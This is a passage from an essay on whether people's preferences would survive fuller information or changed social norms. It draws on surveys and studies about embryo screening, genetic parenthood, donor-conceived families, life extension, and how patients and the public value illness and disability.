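| Embryo screening | 43 per cent | 5 points |
| Gene editing | 34 per cent | 4 points |
| SAT course | 69 per cent | 4 points |

The increases are statistically significant but small, given that the two groups heard figures 80 points apart. They were about the same for all three services, including the SAT course, which most Americans already know about. If popularity worked by making a service seem less strange, it should have had little effect on the SAT course. Respondents may have wanted to do what others do. They may also have reasoned that top colleges have a limited number of places, so a child without an advantage that nine in ten others have will fall behind. A question about preventing a childhood disease would better separate these two motives, because one child's good health doesn't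 usually come at another's expense.

A number in a questionnaire is a weak substitute for ten years among friends with screened children, so real social norms could have a much larger effect. According to UCLA Anderson Review, it isn't clear whether the same people would want the service if they knew more about it. Willingness to use screening can also vary without a difference in moral views. Respondents under 35 put their likelihood of using it at 48 per cent, 5 points above the whole sample, but their views on whether it was morally acceptable were no different.

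IVF is the usual example of a technology that people came to accept. Meyer and colleagues cite a 1969 Harris poll in which most Americans objected to it. In 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born, over 60 per cent supported it and would consider using it themselves. In the 2022 survey, 78 per cent called it morally acceptable or not a moral issue, and 6 per cent called it wrong.

The 1978 jump in approval can't have come from seeing friends use IVF, because only one IVF baby had been in the news and hardly anyone knew a couple who had tried it. But everyone now knew that IVF could produce a healthy baby, which is information about the option itself. Opinion may also have drifted for other reasons in the nine years between the polls. Custom may have helped raise approval since then, though later polls asked different questions.

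Television can make a way of life seem normal even when few people nearby live that way. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied the spread of Globo, a Brazilian network whose soap operas mostly showed small families. Its signal reached different areas in different years, so they could compare similar women with and without it. Those with it had fewer children. In *The Power of TV* (2009), Robert Jensen and Emily Oster followed villages in India as cable television arrived. Afterwards, women were less likely to say that they wanted their next child to be a son or that it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife.

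These studies are better evidence than polls because they follow what happened as the programmes spread, but they don't show why viewers changed. A viewer in rural India might have learned that daughters in the cities earn money and support their parents, or might have wanted to be like the women on the screen. Most people who welcome the decline in son preference welcome it because the preference harms girls, and they would not have welcomed an increase if television had caused one instead.

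People don't always come to accept what is on sale. Americans have been eating genetically modified ingredients since the 1990s, but in a 2018 Pew Research Center survey 49 per cent said that genetically modified food was worse for health than other food, up from 39 per cent two years earlier. Shoppers often don't know which products contain these ingredients, so they can eat them for years without getting used to the idea. The case therefore doesn't count against Yudkowsky's condition, which requires friends who have visibly and happily said yes.

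### Reversing the custom

A fairer test would be whether people still accept a practice after it stops being customary. Suppose parents refuse the DNA offer while it is strange and accept it once their friends have. Their friends then lose interest, and children with DNA become the norm again. The parents should go back to refusing if they had only been following their friends, but if they had learned that the new children were healthy and easy to love, they would still have that reason to accept.

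Persistence alone would not be enough evidence, because people can also keep wanting something out of habit. The electricity customers with the unreliable supply also wanted to keep it. The test therefore needs a second group who start from the opposite custom. For example, it could compare a town where all children have always had DNA with one where none have. Some adults from each town would spend ten years in the other and then go home. Researchers would ask them what they want for their next child before they leave, while they are away and after they return.

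| Pattern of answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They want whatever their present neighbours have | Conformity |
| They want whatever they grew up with, throughout | Attachment to the familiar |
| Both groups want the same thing once they have known both customs | Something about the options themselves |

The questions would have to specify that the child would not suffer for being different; otherwise parents like Dev would seem to be conformists. The questions should also include the DNA control.

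By this standard, an attachment to DNA survives social normalisation only if people from both towns have it after living under both customs. The standard is strict, and it would count against many things people care about deeply, such as a religion or a national cuisine, which people usually love because they grew up with them. Such a love need not be mistaken, but we can't say that if the alternative were normal, everyone would share it or everyone would give it up.

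Researchers cannot run this test on the DNA offer, but for practices that already exist, such as favouring sons or screening embryos, they could follow migrants who move between countries with different customs and later return. Migrants are an imperfect sample because people who choose to leave home may care less than others about doing what their neighbours do.

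## Children: is the wish for a child of one's own a wish for shared genes?

Most people who want a child of their own never have to explain what they mean, because the child they raise shares their genes, takes after them, grew inside one of them, exists because of something they did, and is undisputedly theirs. Adoption and fertility treatment separate these things. People's choices when they can have only some of them, and their feelings years later, are better evidence of what they want than their answers to a hypothetical offer.

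### Six wishes in one

| Part of the wish | A choice that gives it up | What the parent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Shared genes | A woman carries a baby from a donor's egg | Pregnancy and raising the child |
| Resemblance | A couple adopts a child of another race | Raising the child |
| Pregnancy | A surrogate carries an embryo made from the woman's own egg | Shared genes and raising the child |
| Having brought the child about | A couple adopts a newborn | Raising the child almost from birth |
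| Raising the child | A man donates sperm | Shared genes |
| Social recognition | A woman raises her female partner's genetic child where the law doesn't count her as a parent | Raising the child |

Some people choose a more complicated procedure to keep the genetic tie to their child. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have 37 genes of their own, and faults in these can cause serious disease. A woman with such a fault could use a donor's egg. She could also choose mitochondrial donation, in which doctors combine her nuclear DNA with a donor's healthy mitochondria, so the child gets nearly all its genes from her and the father. She can carry and raise the child either way, so if she chooses mitochondrial donation, it is probably for the genes or for the resemblance that comes with them.

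*'Genes versus children'* (2020) warns that such techniques have a lower chance of success and reinforce the idea that the genetic link matters. It also describes couples who go through repeated failed treatments in the hope of a genetic child, without considering donation or adoption. Their persistence shows how much they want a genetic child now, but they might want one less if they had thought about the alternatives.

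Genes can also matter because they settle whose child it is. Many of the men interviewed for *Single fathers' experiences of using egg donation and surrogacy* (2023) valued a genetic connection, and some wanted the egg to come from someone other than the surrogate. One remembered thinking that the surrogate was "just growing my baby rather than giving me yours". His worry was partly about her claim to the child, and a change in the law might have eased that worry just as well as using a separate egg donor did.

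### What couples say at the clinic

For *The importance of genetic parenthood for infertile men and women* (2017), Hendriks, Peeraer and colleagues sent questionnaires to both partners in 201 heterosexual couples soon after their first appointment at one of two Belgian fertility clinics. Of the 195 people who replied, 98 per cent preferred a genetic child, but they disagreed much more about how much it mattered.

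| How important is it that the child is genetically yours? | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial: I only want a child who is | 30 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Important: I don't think I would want one who isn't | 32 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Preferable, but I would consider one who isn't | 36 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Not important | 3 per cent | 1 per cent |

Forty of the 104 women and 25 of the 91 men would at least consider a child who was not genetically theirs. Almost all of them expected to have a genetic child, so they had little reason yet to think hard about the alternative. The difference between men and women disappeared after the researchers adjusted for education, since people without a degree cared more about the genetic tie.

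Both men and women thought it more important for the child to be genetically related to their partner than to themselves. Someone who mainly wanted to pass on their own genes would have no obvious reason to answer like that. The answer makes more sense if they want a child who comes from both of them, or if they don't want to deprive their partner of that tie.

The reasons people gave support the same conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 10, reasons to do with a natural process, such as conceiving through sex and having a child who represents the couple's union, scored 6.1. Reasons to do with passing on one's genes, such as carrying on a bloodline or recognising oneself in the child, scored 3.5. Avoiding stigma scored 1.0, though people may not like to admit that they care about it. Many of these couples will go on to have IVF and so give up conceiving through sex, even though it was among the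 highest-scoring reasons.

The answers about love matter most for whether the wish would survive. Of 161 people, 79 thought they would need to be the child's genetic parent to experience a child's love, to have the special bond between parent and child, or both. They were predicting what life with a non-genetic child would be like. If the prediction is false, some of the wish for shared genes resembles Ron's request for the wrong medicine, and it should weaken when people learn the facts. Hendriks and colleagues suspect the prediction may be false, because people tend to overestimate how badly they will feel after a disappointment.

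The preference also varies a great deal between groups. Hendriks and colleagues cite surveys in which 35 per cent of the Swedish public and 78 per cent of the Canadian public thought a genetic tie important. In *Fertility preservation decision making amongst Australian transgender and non-binary adults* (2018), 82 of 244 people thought so. The figure was 71 per cent among those who had stored eggs or sperm and 31 per cent among the rest. People may store eggs or sperm because they value the tie, or they may value it more after the effort of storing them. Because the surveys were worded differently, we can't tell from them how much of the variation comes from custom, but a wish that everybody had by nature would probably vary less.

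### Families without the genetic tie

The psychologist Susan Golombok has followed a group of British families since around 2000 to find out whether missing biological ties harm them. *A Longitudinal Study of Families Formed Through Third-Party Assisted Reproduction* (Golombok, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared 65 families who had used surrogacy, donor eggs or donor sperm with 52 who had conceived without help. Overall, it found no differences in the psychological well-being of the mothers or their 20-year-old children, or in the quality of family relationships.

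Mothers who had used donor eggs were a partial exception. They averaged 17.0 on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean more family problems. Mothers who had used donor sperm, and so shared genes with their children, averaged 8.7. Surrogacy mothers, most of whom were genetically related to a child they had not carried, averaged 10.9, which suggests that lacking a genetic link to the child may be harder for a mother than not having carried it. But only 17 families had used donor eggs, and the difference across all the groups was not statistically significant. The young adults' own scores did not differ significantly either.

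*A Longitudinal Study of Families Formed Through Reproductive Donation* (Golombok, Ilioi and colleagues, 2017) covers the same families when the children were 14. Surrogacy mothers were more accepting of their children and reported fewer family problems than mothers who had used donor eggs or sperm. Genes can't be the whole explanation, because the mothers who had used donor sperm were genetically related to their children too.

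Imrie, Lysons and colleagues (2023), in *A Longitudinal Study of Families Created Using Egg Donation*, compared 72 families who had five-year-olds from donor eggs with 50 who had used IVF. Parents in the two groups interacted with their children about equally well, except that egg-donation fathers did worse on one measure. Egg-donation mothers reported more stress, less confidence and more anger towards the child. The lack of a genetic link can't explain all of the strain in these families, because the fathers also reported more stress and less confidence, and they are normally the children's genetic fathers. Other possible causes include worry about the donor and the years of treatment.

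Genes and pregnancy are most clearly separated when a woman gives birth to her female partner's genetic child. *Relationships between mothers and children in families formed by shared biological motherhood* (Golombok, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) compared such families with those of lesbian couples who had used donor sperm, where one mother had both a genetic and a gestational tie to the child and the other had neither. Mothers in both kinds of family bonded strongly with their children.

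Adoption removes both ties. In *Preferring a Genetically-Related Child*, the philosopher Rulli (2014) cites a pooled analysis of 39 studies in which children adopted before their first birthday were as securely attached as other children. Adopted children have somewhat more psychological problems on average, but Golombok and colleagues attribute these largely to events before adoption, such as neglect or exposure to drugs in the womb.

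So the prediction that love requires shared genes looks mostly wrong. But some people still care about genes after they become parents. In *'Doing' kinship*, an interview study of heterosexual parents who had used donors, most thought genetics was irrelevant to bonding, yet most also wanted the same donor for all their children so that the siblings would be fully related. They seem to have wanted their children to belong together. They weren't trying to copy their own genes, since a second child from the same donor is no closer genetically to the non-genetic parent than a child from a different donor.

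These findings may make donor families look happier than they are. Only 42 per cent of the parents who used donor sperm had told their children by the time the children were 20, and for ethical reasons the researchers did not interview children who didn't know. Nine of the 26 young adults from these families took part. Mothers who told their children before the age of seven went on to have less negative relationships with them than mothers who told them later. This may be because telling early helps, or because parents who are at ease with donation find it easier to tell.

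A more basic problem is that nobody assigns parents to donor eggs at random. Golombok told the University of Cambridge that "really wanting children seems to trump everything", and the families she studied had wanted children enough to accept a donor. A third of Hendriks's patients would accept only a genetic child, and most of them would never enter such a study. The results should reassure them that they would probably love a child from a donor egg, but can't show that they would stop minding about the genes.

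### Is the preference justified?

Even if a wish for shared genes doesn't depend on false beliefs about love, people may still have no good reason for it. David Velleman, whose criticism of Brandt appeared earlier, thinks there is a good reason to care about genetic ties. In *Family History* (2005), he argues that people learn who they are partly by knowing their relatives, above all their parents. He concludes that it is wrong to create a child while intending to cut it off from them, as people do in donor conception. Velleman is defending the child's interest, not the parents' wish, but if he is right, parents who want to raise their genetic child have a reason that would survive their learning more.

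The philosopher Sally Haslanger, an adoptive mother, replies to Velleman in *Family, Ancestry and Self* (2009). She points out that when Velleman traces his own character to immigrant forebears, he admits that he is speculating. An adopted child can do the same with whatever information the adoption file contains. Resemblance to relatives is also an unreliable source of self-knowledge, because people see likeness where they expect it. Haslanger, who is white, was surprised when a friend said that her adopted son, who is Black, looked a lot like her, because no one had ever mentioned it.

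She also cites evidence that adopted adults mostly get on with their lives much as others do. Low self-esteem and depression were more common among those who had searched for their birth families, though it is unclear whether searching was a cause or a result. Adoptees are more likely to struggle with their identity if the families who raised them put a high value on biological ties. If that is right, some of the harm Velleman describes may come from people sharing his view.

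Haslanger seems right that people can form a healthy identity without knowing their genetic parents. But she accepts that the need for a sense of genetic connection appears strong, and by Velleman's figures perhaps half of adoptees search for their genetic relatives. Many want information but not a continuing relationship. This supports telling children where they came from and letting them find out more, which is much less than Velleman asks for.

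Rulli imagines that you have just decided to become a parent when you learn that the local fire station has taken in an abandoned newborn, whom you could adopt easily and cheaply. She assumes for the sake of argument that you ought to adopt unless you have a weighty reason to have a child of your own instead, and examines eight possible reasons. She thinks the wish for a child who looks like you is too trivial. Wanting a child with your musical talent is more serious, but good parents have to be ready for a child without it, and a genetic child may lack it too. Wanting to live on through descendants is no reason to prefer a genetic child either, because your genetic share halves with every generation, while an adopted child can carry on your values and customs. She allows that some women's wish to experience pregnancy may be weighty enough.

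In discussing family resemblance, Rulli supposes that doctors could predict that a particular adopted child would look more like you than your genetic child would. She finds it hard to imagine that people who say they want resemblance would choose the adopted child. She argues from this that resemblance can't justify the genetic preference, since people value it only as a sign of the genetic tie. If her guess is correct, it also suggests that many people want the tie for its own sake, which would make the wish more likely to survive, whether or not it is justified. Nobody seems to have asked prospective parents which child they would choose, though a survey could easily include the question.

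Rulli grants that the genetic tie may have some value in itself. If a hospital swapped two newborns by mistake, most people would say that both couples had gone home with the wrong child. But she argues that this value can't be very important to being a parent, because it would be reprehensible to favour a genetic child over an adopted sibling. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people can have strong preferences about which child to have without ranking their children afterwards. A remarried woman may badly want her next child to be her new husband's and still love the children of her first marriage just as much.

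Other philosophers are more hostile to the preference. Levy and Lotz, in *Reproductive cloning and a (kind of) genetic fallacy*, argue that it is mistaken and harmful to believe the genetic link is valuable. Di Nucci (2018), in *I love my children*, rejects a comparison with racism but still considers the preference illegitimate because biology is irrelevant to parental love. A commentary published by the Progress Educational Trust describes a similar view about donor-conceived people's wish to know their origins. On that view, the wish is like a girl's wish to be as thin as a model, a product of a culture that we would be better off without. The commentary nevertheless maintains that many donor-conceived people have a significant interest in knowing.

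As discussed earlier under social normalisation, the fact that a wish comes from culture doesn't show that it is mistaken. The critics have a stronger argument when they show that a wish depends on a false belief, such as the belief that adopted babies don't attach to their parents. If someone accepts all the facts and still wants a genetic child, the critics can say that the wish is a poor reason for leaving the newborn at the fire station, but they can't infer that it would disappear.

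### A better child or a related one?

Some philosophers think parents should choose the child who can be expected to have the best life. Julian Savulescu calls this procreative beneficence and applies it to couples choosing among their own embryos. These couples give up no genetic relatedness, because all the embryos are equally theirs. In *Reproductive technologies, risk, enhancement, and the value of genetic relatedness*, Sparrow (2014) points to a tension between this supposed duty and the concern for a genetic tie.

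Sparrow considers a speculative technique that he calls in vitro eugenics. Scientists would make eggs and sperm from the stem cells of embryos, combine them into new embryos and repeat the process, selecting for desired traits each time. If they brought in an unrelated line at every step, a parent would share half their genes with the first embryo, a quarter with the second and an eighth with the third. The third might have the best prospects, but it would be as distantly related to the parent as a great-grandchild. Parents who preferred the first would be giving up some of the child's expected advantages for a closer genetic tie, unless they only feared that the technique was unsafe. Sparrow observes that people in these debates bring up risk selectively.

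People can already make a version of this choice without new technology. In *Why My Children Will Not Be Mine*, Decker hopes that a man with better genes will father the children he raises. He argues that people would gladly change a child's genes to cure cystic fibrosis, so they should also accept a donor who gives the child a better start on average. Hardly any fertile couples do this, which is some evidence that people value more than the child's prospects, though a donor's advantage over an ordinary father might be small and uncertain. Hendriks's patients also had worries unrelated to genes: that a donor might interfere, or that using one would feel like adultery. The DNA offer involves no donor and promises a child who still resembles the parent, so someone could refuse Decker's plan and accept Yudkowsky's.

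One reader warns Decker, who has no children yet, that he will love his children less if they aren't genetically his. Another reader, who used both an egg donor and a sperm donor, reports that his heart melted at the ultrasound and that the lack of shared DNA has been no obstacle in ten years of raising his daughter. This second reader had fertility problems, so he wasn't giving up an easy chance of a genetic child. His experience is evidence against the warning about love, but it is weaker evidence of how a fertile man should expect to feel after turning that chance down.

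In an American survey that Rémy Furrer and colleagues published in 2024, most people approved of screening embryos for disease, but only a minority approved of screening for traits unrelated to disease. The ethicist Ronald Green defends a similar distinction in The Hastings Center's *Do We Have a Moral Obligation to Genetically Enhance our Children?* He thinks parents would have a duty to use safe gene editing to prevent cystic fibrosis but not to raise a child's intelligence, since nobody can predict that a cleverer child would have a better life. Someone who agrees with him could care enormously about a child's welfare and still be unmoved by the "bit smarter" part of the DNA offer.

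Infertility patients also put health first. *Driving factors in treatment decision-making of patients seeking medical assistance for infertility*, a systematic review, found that the chance of pregnancy never mattered more to them than risks to the child's health. It would be more informative to have people choose between a child's health and genetic relatedness. Tinker Tots, an online study announced in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New Citizen Science project explores ethical dilemmas in embryo selection*, doesn't seem to include that choice. Its players choose among embryos with different chances of conditions such as schizophrenia and traits such as musical talent. They then see what other people chose and can play again. If they change their minds, it will be hard to tell whether they thought further about the choice or just followed other players.

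Citizens' juries give people more time than polls do. In 2022 a British jury of people with experience of genetic conditions heard evidence over several days about editing human embryos. A majority voted that the government should consider changing the law to allow it for serious conditions. The jurors were closer to being fully informed than people answering a poll, but they were deciding what the law should permit, not what they wanted for themselves. They also spent those days together, so information was not the only influence on them.

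Support for editing is also weak evidence that people are indifferent to genes. Many couples who risk passing on a serious disease could avoid doing so by adopting or using a donor. Editing appeals to them largely because it would let them have a healthy child who was still genetically theirs. They would happily replace the faulty gene but might be very unhappy if the child didn't inherit their other genes.

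### Does the wish for children survive having them?

All these choices assume that people want a child at all. Parents know what raising one is like, and in two Polish surveys that Konrad Piotrowski published in 2021, more than one in ten said they would not do it again. Most parents didn't express regret, but some might hesitate to admit it even anonymously because it would hurt their child to hear it.

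Parents who regret having children may regret different things. A mother who wishes she had waited until she had money and a reliable partner still wants children, but regrets the circumstances in which she had them. A father who had all the help he needed and still dislikes being a parent has more reason to conclude that he never wanted to be one, though he may love his daughter. Researchers who asked only whether parents would have children again would put the two in the same group.

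Infertile couples who stop treatment raise a similar question. The systematic review suggests that before treatment women are willing to endure a great deal, but that treatment can be harder than they expected. A woman who gives up after four failed cycles may want a child as much as ever, in which case her wish has been outweighed rather than abandoned. If she later finds that she is happy without children, she may have learned something about herself or, like the fox, have lost interest in what she couldn't get.

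The wish to remain childless is also difficult to test because interviews with older childless people leave out those who changed their minds. Nearly all childless 60-year-olds who made the decision in their twenties might say they are content, but someone who made the same decision at 25 and had a child at 35 would not be in the sample. To find out how stable the wish is, researchers would have to follow people from their twenties and ask those who had children why, since someone whose partner insisted on a child may still have wanted to be childless.

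Even a perfect study of this kind would compare people who had each lived only one of the two lives, the problem Paul raised about first-time parents. But some people have raised both a genetic child and a donor-conceived or adopted child, which allows a better comparison for shared genes. Stepfamilies are unsuitable because a stepchild usually arrives later and already has another parent. A woman who adopted a newborn and then gave birth, however, could say what the genetic tie had added, if anything. She still couldn't speak for people who want only a genetic child, because she was willing to adopt.

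## Health: what people want before and after they know the condition

Many people have been both healthy and seriously ill, whereas few have raised both an adopted child and a genetic one. Researchers have also asked people the same health questions twice, adding one fact or promise the second time. These experiences and studies give better evidence than the DNA offer about which stated preferences change, and why. Two common preferences are not to live to a very old age and not to become ill or disabled.

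### Living to 120

In 2013 Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120 (*Living to 120 and Beyond*). Fifty-six per cent said no and 38 per cent said yes, although 68 per cent thought most other people would want the treatments. The question was deliberately vague about how the treatments would work and didn't promise good health, so some people who said no may have been imagining extra decades of poor health.

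Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, asked 1,000 people whether they would want to live to 85, to 120, to 150 or indefinitely if they stayed youthful in mind only, in body only, or in both. When guaranteed only one of the two, 653 people chose 85. When guaranteed both, 458 of those 653 switched to 120 or longer. With both guaranteed, 797 of the 1,000 chose at least 120, and 42 per cent wanted to live indefinitely.

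So 458 people had objected to a failing mind or body, not to living to 120. The other 195 still wanted to stop at 85. In a second survey of 1,500 people, the promise of health raised the share who wanted to reach 120 from 57.4 to 74.4 per cent. That removed about two-fifths of the refusals, compared with seven-tenths in the first survey.

Donner and colleagues conclude that people reject longer lives because they wrongly equate them with longer frailty. They cite research in which people who lived past 110 had age-related diseases for only about the last 5 per cent of their lives, compared with 18 per cent for other people. But those people are exceptional, and nobody knows whether a treatment that extended life would keep everyone else as healthy. Promising health changes the offer rather than correcting a mistake about the old one, so a person who refuses a frail life to 120 and accepts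 a healthy one need not have changed their mind. They have told us more exactly what they want.

Two other recent surveys that promised good health did not find similar enthusiasm, which suggests that people have substantial objections besides frailty. A poll by A4LI (2025), an American group that campaigns for longevity research, promised good health to respondents and their loved ones. Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, surveyed 2,003 adults in Singapore with a question modelled on Donner's.

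| Survey | What it promised | Ages on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, published 2016 | Youthful mind and body | 85, 120, 150, indefinitely | 80 per cent chose 120 or longer |
| United States, 2025 | Good health for you and your loved ones | Under 80, 80–90, 90–100, over 100 | 17 per cent chose over 100 |
| Singapore, 2024 | Optimal physical and mental health forever | Up to 60, 60–90, 90–120, 120–150, over 150 | 8 per cent chose over 120 |

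Rosenthal and colleagues suspect that culture explains part of the contrast with Donner's result, since earlier research found that people in Western countries wanted longer lives than people in Eastern ones. Culture can't explain the large gap between the two American surveys. The lists of ages probably matter, because Donner's respondents could not choose 95 and some may have rounded up to 120. Even if everyone in the A4LI poll who chose 90 to 100 had done the same, though, the total would have been only 46 per cent. Staying youthful is also more attractive than staying in good health, which some people may take to mean good health for a 95-year-old. People who have never thought about the question may also treat the list as a hint about what is normal, and the lowest age on Donner's list is 85.

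Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025) describes a survey that asked 8,750 American adults what age they wanted to live to and let them enter any age up to 200. The median answer was 90, the same as in 2013, and 7 per cent wanted to reach 120 or more, according to the full results from Pew Research Center (2025). The question didn't mention health, so many people presumably had ordinary old age in mind.

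### The refusals that remain

Between a fifth and a quarter of the people in Donner's two surveys declined to live to 120 even in good health. The 2013 Pew survey suggests possible reasons. Two-thirds of its respondents thought that longer lives would strain natural resources, two-thirds thought that only wealthy people would get life-extending treatments, and 58 per cent called the treatments fundamentally unnatural. Of the people who thought the treatments would be bad for society, 83 per cent didn't want them personally, compared with 24 per cent of those who thought they would be good for society. Some people may therefore refuse out of concern for others, and their refusals are little evidence of whether they would enjoy being 110. Belief in life after death made almost no difference to whether people wanted the treatments.

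People expect others to want what they themselves refuse, and this finding is harder to interpret. They may think they care more about society than their neighbours do. Or they may want the extra years, feel that asking for them would look greedy, and find it easier to attribute the wish to someone else.

Futurism describes a different question, in which about 900 American adults considered a pill that would let them live forever at their current age. A third would take it, 42 per cent would not and the rest were unsure. Frailty can't explain most of these refusals, although some older people might have refused because the pill would keep them frail. Someone could also want to live to 120, or for another forty years, without wanting to live forever.

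People also expect to lose things other than their health. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* cites a 2018 survey in which 1,500 Japanese people wanted to live to 77.1 on average, although life expectancy was 81.1 years for men and 87.3 for women. People who wanted shorter lives were more likely to report illness, money troubles, isolation and anxiety about old age. Even more people might accept a longer life if a survey guaranteed them company and a pension as well as health.

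Many people put health ahead of length of life. In National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, 64 per cent would accept a shorter life if it were free from physical and mental decline. In *Measuring patients’ medical treatment preferences in advance care planning*, 77 per cent preferred care that was more likely to shorten their lives but caused no major health problems. These patients were planning their own future care, so they had more reason than most to take the question seriously. But how much life people should be willing to give up depends on how bad the health problems would be, and healthy people and patients disagree about that.

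### Putting a number on an illness

Health economists often use the time trade-off to measure how bad a condition is. A person imagines living for ten more years with the condition and then dying. The interviewer offers a shorter life in full health and varies its length until the person finds the two lives equally good. Someone who finds seven healthy years as good as ten with the condition values the condition at 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. Someone who wouldn't give up any time to be healthy values it at 1, the same as full health.

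Ten years in a health state valued at 0.7 count as seven quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A cure at the start of those ten years would gain three QALYs, and health services can compare that gain with what other treatments achieve for the same money. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) points out that in Britain these values come from the general public. If the public is wrong about what an illness is like, the health service may spend its money on the wrong treatments.

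Hansen, Stavem and Rand (2021) note in *Time trade-off with someone to live for* that some people's answers to time trade-off questions reflect other parts of their lives as well as the illness. A father might refuse to give up a single year of life in exchange for full health because he wants to see his daughter grow up, and the calculation would then treat his illness as no worse than full health.

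*Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* compares how patients and the public value life with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. Patients gave severe disease an average value of 0.73, and the public gave it 0.65. With fistulas, which are abnormal channels that open near the anus, the averages were 0.69 and 0.59. The public would therefore give up about one more year in every ten than patients would to avoid severe disease with fistulas. Thirty per cent of patients would not give up any life to avoid severe disease without fistulas, compared with 10 per cent of the public. The two groups gave almost identical values to the mild forms.

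Pain can reverse the usual difference between patients and the public. *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* (Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues, 2005) found that people who lived with pain rated it as worse than other people did, which means patients are not simply more cheerful about everything. The researchers had expected this result because pain has no clear outward signs, so people without it underestimate how bad it is.

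### The disability paradox

In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger called a similar disagreement about quality of life the "disability paradox". They interviewed people with serious, lasting disabilities, and just over half called their quality of life good or excellent, although outsiders tend to assume that such disabilities make life miserable.

One explanation is that healthy people focus on the loss. If you ask them about paraplegia, they picture the accident and the first months in a wheelchair rather than an ordinary day ten years later, when the person is worrying about work or what to cook for dinner.

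Healthy people may also underestimate how well they would adapt. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, studied people with kidney failure who depended on a machine to clean their blood. For a week, these patients and a group of healthy people reported their mood whenever a pocket computer beeped, at random moments. The patients' moods were only slightly worse, whereas healthy people generally expect such patients to feel far worse. Because people reported how they felt at that moment, the result didn't depend on how they judged their lives overall.

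The groups might instead use the scale differently. A patient who rates life at 70 out of 100 may be comparing it with the worst week in hospital, while a healthy person may be comparing it with running a marathon. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a test of this idea in which people with and without diabetes or emphysema rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. The patients didn't give higher scores in general, but they ranked their own illness as less serious relative to the other items than people without it did, which a shift in the scale can't produce.

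*Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* provides some contrary evidence from people with spinal cord injuries. They expected their health to rise by 0.16 on a rating scale between the first interview and the third, but their ratings rose by only 0.06. Their forecasts were accurate with the time trade-off, in which answers are given in years of life. This suggests that the rating scale's meaning shifted as they got used to their injuries. Researchers should therefore be more cautious about ratings out of 100 than about answers in years of life.

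Patients might also pretend to be happier than they are. To check, Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half of them that the call came from their clinic. They told the others only that university researchers were asking local people about their lives. Both groups reported the same satisfaction with life.

*It must be awful for them* proposes that people judge a state by how far it is from their current one, so neither group need be wrong. A healthy person sees paraplegia as a huge loss, but someone who has had it for years takes it as the starting point and notices smaller changes for better or worse. If this is right, telling healthy people more about paraplegia may not make the two groups agree, because healthy people would still judge it from full health.

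### Reminding people that they would adapt

In several experiments, researchers tried to supply what healthy people seem to be missing. They asked people to recall good and bad events in their own lives, and to consider whether their feelings had faded with time and whether they had expected them to fade. According to Loewenstein and Ubel, people who did this exercise gave higher ratings to life with paraplegia or an amputated lower leg.

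The exercise also changed some choices about other people's lives. In *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005) had 359 people choose between programmes that would save healthy people and programmes that would save people with paraplegia. Those who did the exercise first put a higher value on saving the people with paraplegia. The values they gave to saving people who already had paraplegia and people who would newly acquire it were within 2 per cent of each other. Without the exercise, the difference was much larger.

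But the exercise made no significant difference when people had to decide what they would give up themselves. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2008), in *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations*, asked 1,117 Americans about paraplegia, severe pain, amputation below the knee, and a colostomy, where the bowel empties into a bag through an opening in the abdomen. Some answered with the time trade-off and others with the standard gamble, in which people give the highest risk of death they would accept for a cure. The result held for both methods. An earlier summary of the experiment, Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2005), also titled *Considering Adaptation in Preference Elicitations*, reports average values of 0.73 for paraplegia and 0.84 for amputation.

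Damschroder and colleagues suggest that thinking about adaptation changes what people expect an illness to feel like, but not how much they would give up to avoid it. Patients' own answers support this. In a study that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, people with colostomies were in much the same mood as people without them. Yet half of those with colostomies said that if they had 120 months to live, they would give up at least 18 of them to have normal bowels again, which values life with a colostomy at 0.85 of life with normal bowels. Many dialysis patients would give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

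Loewenstein and Ubel think this is because people care about their abilities and about having a life that is meaningful to them, as well as about their mood. If so, the wish to avoid disability would survive learning that disabled people are often happy, because happiness was only part of the reason for it. That seems the best reading of these results, though spending a few minutes recalling old disappointments falls far short of full information.

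Other experiments show that more direct information can change people's choices. In *Sick but satisfied*, the descriptions of some illnesses stated how satisfied the person would be with their life or health. High satisfaction made respondents more willing to choose a longer life in poor health over a shorter one in full health. This may have worked when the exercise did not because people who are told they will be satisfied don't have to work out whether they would adapt. But the respondents had to assume the descriptions were true, and no one can guarantee a real patient that they will be satisfied.

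Vivid information can also push people the other way. In *Impact of Disgust on Intentions to Undergo Colorectal Surgery*, 319 people without cancer imagined needing bowel surgery. Those who received details and pictures of how to care for the opening in the abdomen were less willing to have the operation. The pictures were accurate, but so are the studies in which people with colostomies feel much as others do. To fully inform a patient, a doctor would have to show both, and the patient's answer might depend on which came last. The same problem arises in Velleman's example of the professor and the film of Los Angeles traffic.

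### Current and former patients

People who have lived with a condition don't need pictures or exercises to understand what it is like. In *Misremembering colostomies*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 567 members of the public and 195 people who had been given colostomies, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed and regained normal bowel function. Current patients, former patients and the public all did the time trade-off. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and their answers were close to the public's.

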